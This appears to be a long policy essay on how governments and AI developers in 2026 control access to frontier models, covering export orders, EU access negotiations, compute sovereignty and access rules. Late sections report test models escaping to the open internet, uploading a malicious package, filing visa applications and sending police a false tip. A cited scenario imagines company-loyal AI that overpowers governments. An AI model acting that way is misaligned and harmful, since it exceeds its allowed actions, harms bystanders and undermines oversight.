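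Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $100 million and a suspension like Anthropic's $600 million (both figures are invented). The developer would expect to lose less by accepting the delay if it thought refusing had more than a one in six chance of leading to a suspension. After June 2026, a cautious board could easily have put the chance that high. The government would then get its way without issuing an order, and the developer would have no order to challenge in court.

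The White House finished the testing framework in August but shared it only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could qualify. According to a few leaked terms in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers and officials would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would join the review. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner status perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

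The administration's defenders cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that the government might have to classify its tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, also objected. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

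The White House does not appear to have taken over the companies' customer lists. By October both Anthropic and OpenAI were running their own application systems, and Anthropic involved the government only in its highest tier. The government may have more say over models that developers have not yet released, but outsiders cannot tell because the list of partners and the criteria are not public. By contrast, companies that Anthropic rejects can read its requirements.

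### China's control over its developers

The Chinese government has more ways to control its developers and less need to justify using them. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the service. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing a model with at least 2,000 questions, plus a separate set of questions it should decline, of which it must decline at least 95 percent. China therefore already has a general approval system for public AI services, which Trump's executive order ruled out for American models.

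Beijing can also use informal pressure. In November 2020 regulators halted the $37 billion share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ant then reorganised its business to satisfy the regulators. Anthropic also angered the US government by criticising it in public, but it sued and won in one of two courts. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

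But a government can't make up for missing technology by giving orders. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The newspaper reported that the training repeatedly failed, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and delayed the model.

China's preference for open-weight models also limits its government's power over them. Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing its next Kimi model, but it can't withdraw copies of earlier ones that Airbnb or anyone else may have downloaded. The US government could end worldwide use of Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic had kept the weights. A government that wants to be able to recall a model therefore benefits when developers keep control of access, even if it distrusts them.

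### Who depends on whom?

One reading of 2026 is that the state is in charge. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, despite thinking it was a mistake. OpenAI limited its release when the government merely asked. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic relied on the government's own courts. No American developer openly defied a binding order, and it is hard to see how one could have, with its offices, staff and most of its data centres under American law.

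Another reading is that companies and the state share power. The administration restored the June models after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic, which knew far more than the officials did about what the models could do. Under the executive order, developers help the government determine whether a model is powerful enough for the programme to cover. The state was also divided. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the department was telling judges that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Judge Lin then overruled the president's ban.

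The state can also be seen as dependent on the companies it commands. The US government has no frontier model of its own, so when it drops one company it has to buy from another. The older school that Farrell and Newman wrote against, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence in global networks to be mutual and to become more equal over time, and that view has some force between Washington and its AI companies. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic, and he gave the military six months to stop using Claude.

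| Episode | What the government wanted | What it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia's sales to China, 2025–26** | To stop sales, later to profit from them | Export licences | Sales of the H20 stopped within days; Nvidia later won permission to sell, at a price |
| **Claude for the military, 2026** | Claude without two limits | An ultimatum, then exclusion | Anthropic kept the limits; the courts split |
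| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026** | No access for foreigners | An export control order | Shutdown for everyone the same day; lifted after 18 days |
| **GPT-5.6, June 2026** | A narrower release | A request | OpenAI started with trusted partners |

The government quickly succeeded in stopping companies from selling something, but did much worse at making them supply something on its terms. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". It was able to punish Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it, so competition between developers strengthened the government's position, as it does for any customer. With only one good supplier, Hegseth would have found it much harder to threaten to drop that supplier, and might have had to try the Defense Production Act.

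The United States government can overrule these companies when it wants to restrict access, excluding users whom they would have accepted. The companies are closer to being beyond state control when they refuse a customer. In these episodes, Washington never made a developer serve a customer it had turned away. Windsurf got no help from the government when Anthropic cut its access to Claude, and a small security company that fails Anthropic's requirements has no official to appeal to.

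The government is also limited in how often it can restrict American models, because users who lose one for 18 days may move to a Chinese model that Washington can't switch off. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot unveiled in July, had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States held itself back.

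### Could a company outgrow its government?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the balance could change. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, as when software makers use Mythos to fix flaws that similar models could exploit. Users can choose among several suppliers for now, because the leading companies are only a few months apart. But if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up so much that a few months' lead becomes a very large gap in ability.

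At today's pace, a company with a three-month lead is ahead in ability by three months of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the same three months would equal two and a half years of today's progress. Competitors would speed up too, but the leader would do so first and might extend its lead before they sped up.

In Cotra's scenario, only the leading company's own AI could defend against its AI, so the police and the army would have to rely on that company. If the company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though double agents ran the government. Alternatively, the company could refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

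Cotra published this on 5 June, a week before the government shut down Anthropic's two best models. A reader posting as Linch replied on 28 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Under nationalisation, the president's officials would control what the models value and who may use them, which would also concentrate power. That summer's events fit Linch's prediction better than Cotra's, though neither had come true by December.

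AI's physical infrastructure also counts against Cotra's scenario. A company can't hide the data centres that frontier AI needs, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from companies that the government can also command. Officials could order the electricity cut off if they recognised the danger in time. But a company with a superhuman model might be able to conceal how far ahead it was, and a government that relied on the model for its own defence would be reluctant to turn it off. The scenario also requires the leading company's advantage to grow, and Raschka's figures on released models show no sign of that yet.

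Cotra's scenario exposes a weakness in controls on access. By Anthropic's account, the June order applied to customers and to the company's foreign employees, but not to its American staff. When the government stops sales of a model, a company that gets its power from using the model itself loses much less than one that gets it from selling it, and gains an advantage over everyone who can no longer buy the model. Cotra therefore wants almost the reverse of the June order, a law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Cotra would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have a third party check that they follow both rules. The first rule would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone, though both the company and the government considered it too dangerous for general release.

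## What can other governments and international bodies do?

Most governments cannot command a frontier developer. If a company refuses them access, by its own choice or on the US government's orders, they have to persuade someone abroad or use the laws that apply to the company's business in their territory. The European Union should be better at this than most, since it has a large market and a detailed AI law. But its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took five months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

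### How ENISA got Mythos

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, European banks, software companies and governments could not use its Mythos model to test their defences, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). By 11 May the European Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access. Anthropic chose the participants, but the White House also opposed adding more. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best testers and feared leaks. He said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, was "an unknown quantity". The British institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, so being foreign did not in itself rule out ENISA, the EU's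 cybersecurity agency.

OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that it offered the Commission its own restricted cybersecurity model that same week. A government that can't compel one developer may still get something similar from a competitor.

Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May. At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure, as Pisonero Hernández explained in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. At this stage, the obstacle was agreeing on terms, not a refusal by Anthropic or Washington.

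The American export order of 12 June then made Washington the obstacle. ENISA seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a model it was already using. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted it among the organisations that lost access, but on 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA still met Anthropic on 18 June, but the Commission also had to negotiate with the White House. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and heard that there was "zero chance" of one.

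Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. American officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and turned to export law because it was the quickest tool. That law distinguishes people by nationality, which is a poor way to identify dangerous users, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but it made no practical difference to ENISA. He accepts that Europe's dependence is real, since one government had withdrawn the models from the whole world on evidence it did not disclose.

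Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is unclear who was responsible for the delay after that. Anthropic and the Commission were still negotiating the scope of ENISA's access, and neither said whether American officials helped decide it.

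On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

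### What the EU could demand

Until 2 August 2026, the EU could only ask frontier AI firms to cooperate. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing in May. Anthropic declined, citing short notice. In July it sent a member of its technical staff instead of the policy chief the committee had requested, according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

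On 2 August the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against the developers of the most advanced models. *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is obeying the law if the developer's documents don't provide enough information. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

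These powers don't cover everything Europeans wanted from Mythos. For example, a European electricity company might want to use Mythos to search its control software for flaws. The AI Office could demand access to study whether the model is dangerous, but it could not order Anthropic to serve the company. ENISA wanted to understand the model, which the law helps with, but it also wanted to protect European systems, and it needed Anthropic's consent to use the model for that.

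The harshest penalty, making a company withdraw its model from Europe, is also a poor fit for this problem. A company that wants to sell there will fear it, but a government that complains about not having the model gains nothing by banning it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the AI Act applies to foreign developers when they place a model on the European market. A developer that kept a model out of Europe entirely could argue that the law did not cover it.

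American law could also conflict with European law. If the US government had banned foreign access to Mythos while the EU required it, Anthropic would have had to break one law or the other. It would presumably have obeyed the US government and contested any EU fine, because its headquarters and most of its business are in the United States.

The Commission has not said whether its powers helped ENISA get access to Mythos, which came 39 days after they took effect. It had said in May that it would use them to get access "if needed". But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and Commission officials prefer to start with informal talks.

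Staffing also limits them. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. Independent testing would be valuable if the office could do enough of it. Outsiders learned of one recent set of incidents because Anthropic chose to publish it. On 9 September the company disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

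The Commission now wants a standing arrangement, and its action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes a blueprint for organising access to models. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, expects the blueprint to matter for "the choice of the trusted users". The Commission is also building a secure testing platform with ENISA and its own research centre, to be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would address one cause of delay, the lack of agreed security arrangements, but developers would still have to agree to take part.

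### Where AI data centres are and who controls them

Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence by attracting data centres. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide control over AI computing into three levels: the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and that of the company that supplied its AI chips. They checked where the largest American, Chinese and European cloud companies offered AI chips to customers.

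Using the Oxford researchers' data, the *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI and more than 150 had none. American companies operated 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so the United States and China together had about 95 percent of the total. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. The count covers clouds open to customers, so it omits government supercomputers and data centres that companies keep for themselves. Including the companies' private data centres would probably make the American share larger.

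A country can therefore host AI computing without controlling the other two levels. The host government can tax a data centre, inspect it, refuse it a permit or cut off its electricity. These powers let the government stop the data centre from working but not make it run a particular model, because the developer controls the weights. Any European data centre that was serving Fable 5 on 12 June still had its chips and electricity the next morning, but its customers had lost access to the model.

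Hosting data domestically does not keep it out of a foreign government's reach. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when the companies store it abroad. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

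A host government has the most leverage before construction, while the company still needs land, power and permits. The United Arab Emirates used this position in 2025 to attract Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A host could ask for reserved computing capacity or a long notice period in return for its electricity. But the Emirati project also needed American export licences for its chips, which no contract with OpenAI could guarantee.

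A few governments control a different chokepoint. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019. In theory, it could also threaten to withhold them from suppliers to American companies, but ASML makes the light sources for these machines in California, so the United States could retaliate quickly. The Dutch also rely on the United States for defence, which makes such a threat hard to believe except in an extreme case.

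### What international agreements require

No international agreement gives a foreign government a right to use a frontier model, and none can directly order a company to provide one.

| Instrument | Whom it commits | What it can require of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Global Digital Compact, 2024** | UN member states, without legal force | Nothing; it appeals to companies |
| **UN scientific panel and global dialogue** | Nobody; one gives advice and the other is a forum | Nothing |
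| **Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024** | States that ratify it, with legal force | Nothing directly; each state applies it through its own measures |
| **US and China talks, 2026** | The two governments, mostly by spoken assurances | Nothing so far, though each could give orders at home |
| **Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027** | G20 members, if they agree | Nothing unless governments turn it into law |

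The wording of the Global Digital Compact shows how differently the UN treats states and companies. Governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law by 2030, but only "call on" companies to respect human rights. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) finds the same pattern in the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which "encourages" companies to obey the law. In the compact, governments also requested a proposal for an office to coordinate existing UN work, but did not create an agency to regulate AI.

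The compact did lead to a scientific panel of 40 experts, which first met in July 2026, and to a regular dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments. But climate scientists publish most of the evidence the IPCC needs, whereas a few companies hold much of the important evidence on frontier AI, and the AI panel can't make them share it.

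The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only binding treaty of the five. The Council's members and several other countries negotiated it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. The treaty covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". States may also exempt activities that protect their national security, the ground on which the US government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

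The United States and China could do more than any of these bodies, because together they can give orders to almost every frontier developer. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this agreement.

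Other countries might be safer if these talks succeeded, but they would not necessarily get better access. Two governments that agreed to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands might well restrict everyone else. In 1953 President Eisenhower took a more generous approach, proposing to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to seek the bomb. An AI version might offer a foreign agency guaranteed access to a model in return for inspections and limits on use. Chesterman sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the nuclear agency that followed, and he notes that AI is much harder to define and contain than uranium.

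Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain presides over the G20 in 2027, so it could discuss the compact there with the United States and China, which are both members. The proposal is mainly about keeping AI under human control, though independent checks would give outsiders some information about models they can't use. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and Burnham wants international principles before a British law on AI, so for now he has no domestic rules to offer as an example.

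### Does authority still match power?

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) attributes this weakness to international law giving authority to states while private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. UN bodies are badly suited to dealing with this because they often oppose giving companies a direct part in negotiations. Many states also have little part in them. In 2024 the UN found that the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives it examined, and that more than a hundred countries had joined none.

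Chesterman concedes that states keep strong powers. They can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on companies, and American chip controls show that such powers can work. In the most extreme option he describes, a state could nationalise an AI company that became essential to its security. Britain did something similar in 1858, after a rebellion in India, when it dissolved the government of the East India Company, a trading company with its own army, and transferred the company's territories and soldiers to the Crown.

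That concession is larger than it looks because it applies very unevenly. The United States had both authority and power in June, when it shut down two models in an evening with one letter. The European Commission had authority over a market of about 450 million people but lacked the power to get its own agency, ENISA, into Glasswing. Chesterman partly anticipates this by noting that the chokepoints are in a few jurisdictions as well as a few firms. But a shift of power from most states to two would call for different remedies than a shift from states to companies. Nationalising Anthropic, for example, would increase American control over the company but leave ENISA no better off.

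### Public computing programmes

The most popular response has been for governments to pay for computing capacity of their own.

| Programme | Approximate cost | AI chips | Main supplier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JUPITER, Germany** | €500 million | 24,000 | Nvidia | Opened in September 2025 |
| **Isambard-AI, Britain** | £225 million | 5,400 | Nvidia | Opened in July 2025 |
| **IndiaAI Mission** | $1.25 billion, including models and training | 38,000 by late 2025 | Mostly Nvidia | Renting to Indian users at subsidised prices |
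| **EU "gigafactories"** | €20 billion, public and private | Up to 500,000 at five sites | Not yet chosen | Announced in 2025 |

These programmes have made real progress, and university researchers can now use more chips than they could ever afford. They are still small by industry standards. If each chip in the table counts as one H100, JUPITER has about 1.4 percent of the computing capacity that OpenAI was using in December 2025, and the Indian programme has about 2 percent. The five gigafactories would come much closer to that capacity, particularly with newer chips, but OpenAI will have grown by the time they open.

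Cost is a bigger problem if the aim is to compete at the frontier. On the trend Korinek and Vipra reported, the compute for one frontier training run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026, $12 billion in 2027 and $35 billion in 2028. The EU's €20 billion would cover the first two runs but not the third. It would also have to pay for research staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve users.

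These programmes still depend on foreign chips. Nvidia supplied the AI chips for JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the Swiss supercomputer on which public universities trained Apertus, an open model released in 2025. The French company SiPearl has designed a general-purpose processor for JUPITER, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The US government could restrict later deliveries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew, would have done so for the 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, that were not on its list of close allies. Buying from Huawei would replace one foreign supplier with another, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere could break American export rules.

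Owning chips still gives a government more control than renting them. A country that lost its supplier could keep using the chips it owned until they wore out or became obsolete. It would have several years to find an alternative, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without notice.

### Should Europe build frontier models?

In October 2026 European leaders and executives argued over whether Europe should keep competing in frontier AI. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and how long each version stays available. Mensch pointed out that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski,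 who runs the German translation company DeepL, added that companies now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries. That money leaves Europe if the models are American.

Both Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, believe Europe will gain more by using frontier AI than by building it. A hospital or a car factory can benefit from a model no matter where it was trained. Because frontier training costs so much, Europe might also get more for its money by helping thousands of companies adopt AI than by financing one developer that might never catch up.

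Both camps have interests at stake. Mistral, which investors valued at €21 billion in September, would probably receive much of any public support for European models, and Legora needs the best model it can buy. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, though from a base far smaller than OpenAI's. The case for using foreign models is strongest while several developers compete for European customers, and weakest when a government rather than a supplier ends access, as in June, because that government might do the same to other American models.

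In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, urged European states to make managing their digital dependence a priority. Christakis agrees that Europe should reduce its dependence in the long run but warns against giving up American models in the meantime, since banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

Europe could also prepare for losing access to these models, even if it doesn't try to match them. A public agency could keep tested copies of an open-weight model, along with software already adapted to it, and switch to them if an American supplier cut it off. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes, would fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes. Serving a whole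 government would take many such servers, but JUPITER alone has thousands of times more chips than one copy needs.

Such a reserve would be some months behind the frontier, and security agencies may not trust a Chinese model. The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral have begun developing a European alternative to Mythos, according to The Next Web. But waiting for permission also causes delays. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, around the time Zhipu's open-weight model matched the hacking skills of the Mythos Preview that Europe had first asked for in the spring.

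## Which rules could make access decisions answerable?

Keeping a copy of an open-weight model would reduce the harm from losing access to an American one, but nobody would have to justify the cut-off. A decision about access is answerable if the company has to give a reason and someone outside the company can check that reason and change the decision. Windsurf had no such recourse when Anthropic reduced its access to Claude. Parler challenged its suspension in court, but the judge left it in place.

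Five kinds of rule might change this.

| Approach | Which decision it would change | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to serve** | Refusing a customer, or charging it more than others | A specialised regulator | Constant supervision; perhaps less investment |
| **Competition law** | Favouring one's own products, or buying a supplier that rivals need | Competition authorities and courts | Years of litigation; lost benefits of integration |
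| **Procedural duties** | Refusing or suspending a customer without explanation | An outside reviewer, then courts | Staff, delay and clues for attackers |
| **Self-regulation** | None so far | The companies' own boards | Little money, but the public has to trust the companies |
| **Public ownership** | None or all of them, depending on how much the public owns | Ministers or a public board | The purchase price; political control of access |

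### A duty to serve

In *The New Utilities* (2018), the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman argued for reviving an idea that American reformers used against railway and power companies a century earlier. Rahman treats a service as infrastructure if large-scale production favours a few suppliers, many other activities depend on it, and losing it leaves users open to exploitation. The last condition makes this a theory about power as well as prices. A water company that charges very little can still dominate a town if it is allowed to cut off anyone it dislikes. Rahman would keep such companies out of certain other businesses, require them to serve people fairly, or set up a public alternative.

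In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply the same tradition to each layer of AI. Chip designers and foundries would have to treat customers equally while chips were scarce. Cloud providers would have to serve any customer at uniform, published prices, and model developers could face similar rules for their APIs.

An equal-treatment rule would bar a chip seller from using a priority list that fills every order from companies it has invested in while leaving a university with no chips. But if the seller cut all orders by the same proportion, buyers would order more than they needed, so a regulator would have to check each buyer's needs.

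Published prices would show whether OpenAI charged Harvey, the legal start-up its fund invested in, less than it charged Harvey's competitors. They wouldn't show whether Harvey got faster answers, so a regulator would also have to measure speed. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that such rules are hard to police. A regulator has to audit the company or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

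The usual objection to access rules, that nobody will build something expensive if they have to share it, applies mainly to rules that lower the price. The US Supreme Court raised this objection in 2004 when it declined to make the telephone company Verizon do more for its competitors, and it is a serious concern for models that cost billions of dollars to train. But a developer that has to sell to everyone can still recover its costs if it chooses the price. While competition keeps model prices close to the cost of running the models, a regulator would gain little by setting prices.

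### What competition law can reach

The essential-facilities doctrine is the closest American competition law comes to a duty to serve. A company that wants access has to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor could not feasibly duplicate it, that the monopolist refused access, and that the monopolist could have provided access. Windsurf would probably have failed to show that Anthropic was a monopolist, since Anthropic had an estimated 40 percent of spending on model APIs and Windsurf could buy from Google. A claim against ASML would easily meet the first two conditions. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine, according to Narechania and Sitaraman.

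A ruling in favor of AT&T would also help a cloud provider accused of overcharging rival developers. AT&T's competitors complained that it charged them high prices for wholesale broadband while selling its own internet service cheaply. The court held that AT&T had no duty to sell to them, so it also had no duty to offer them terms on which they could compete.

Regulators can use merger control before a company gains this kind of power. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. The commission feared that Nvidia would use Arm's designs against those competitors, and Nvidia dropped the $40 billion deal two months later. A regulator can also approve a merger on the condition that the company accepts a duty to serve, as China did when Nvidia bought Mellanox.

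Partnerships are harder to stop. In March 2025 the CMA decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. AI companies have built much of their interdependence through similar partnerships, using minority shares and long supply contracts.

A stricter remedy is to bar a company from competing with its customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to stop them favouring their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications in the same way. They would leave chips and clouds together for now, because combining them may have benefits. Google would have to split its cloud business from Google DeepMind. If the rule covered shareholdings, as the Hepburn Act did, Amazon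 and Google would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, which would then need other investors.

Separation is easy to enforce, because a company is either in the forbidden business or not. But it removes only one motive for refusing a customer, which is to protect a competing business. Amazon suspended Parler even though it had no social network of its own.

The EU acted quickly on cloud services by the standards of competition law. The European Commission opened its inquiry on 18 November 2025 and gave Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). It designated both companies under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December, less than 13 months after opening the inquiry.

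Once the companies comply, a European business that keeps its data on Azure should find it easier to use another company's AI tools, but it will not gain a right to be on Azure. The Act's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so AWS could still turn away a European service like Parler. A separate Commission inquiry, which is still open, could lead to further duties.

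### Notice, reasons and appeal

Procedural rules let a company choose its customers but require it to publish its criteria, warn customers before cutting them off, give reasons, and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

In the United States, a customer's right to challenge a disconnection before it happens can depend on whether the utility is privately or publicly owned. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled against Catherine Jackson, a Pennsylvania woman whose electricity company had cut off her power without a hearing. The court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process did not apply to the company because it was private, even though the state regulated it closely and it had a partial monopoly. Four years later the court ruled that a utility owned by the city of Memphis had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them.

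A legislature can require private companies to give reasons for cutting off a customer. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before closing its account, except in cases such as repeated violations or a legal obligation to act sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over the customer's content. It is much less clear whether a model's API counts as hosting.

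Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice before it lost most of its direct access to Claude. Thirty days would have given it time to buy capacity elsewhere before its users noticed, but it would still have lost that access. Procedural rules also can't fix a bad criterion for deciding who gets access, because a developer could publish a rule against serving competitors and apply it consistently.

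No one can hold a hearing for each of the millions of requests a model handles, but appeals make sense for closed accounts, rejected applications and large cuts in capacity. For a single refused request, it may be enough to show the user that it was refused, as Anthropic promised to do after the outcry over Fable 5.

Detailed reasons for a refusal could also help an attacker get through next time. Courts that handle secret evidence sometimes give the full record to a lawyer or judge with security clearance and a summary to the person affected. A reviewer of access decisions could do the same, though a rejected applicant would have little way to challenge a summary that contains only the words "security concerns".

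### The "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for each company to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and to give staff enough power to stop the models from hacking into other systems. It also calls for each company to hire an independent auditor and for a board committee to review the results.

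Trump called the tech firms' agreement to police their own AI development "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. According to its text, it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No public authority receives the audits, according to Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

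The commitment has a larger gap on access, since none of its steps deals with whom a company serves. A developer could pass every audit while refusing to serve any of its competitors' customers. Google is the only one of the three largest cloud providers that signed.

Ten days later the government took a firmer line. Anthropic had told it that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, and another test had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up to oversee the industry, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but did not explain what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

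The task force then asked Emil Michael to design the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Michael is the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, so the company would be sending reports of its own incidents to a former opponent in a contract dispute. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

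*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027. All three states define these incidents so narrowly that none of the known cases has clearly qualified.

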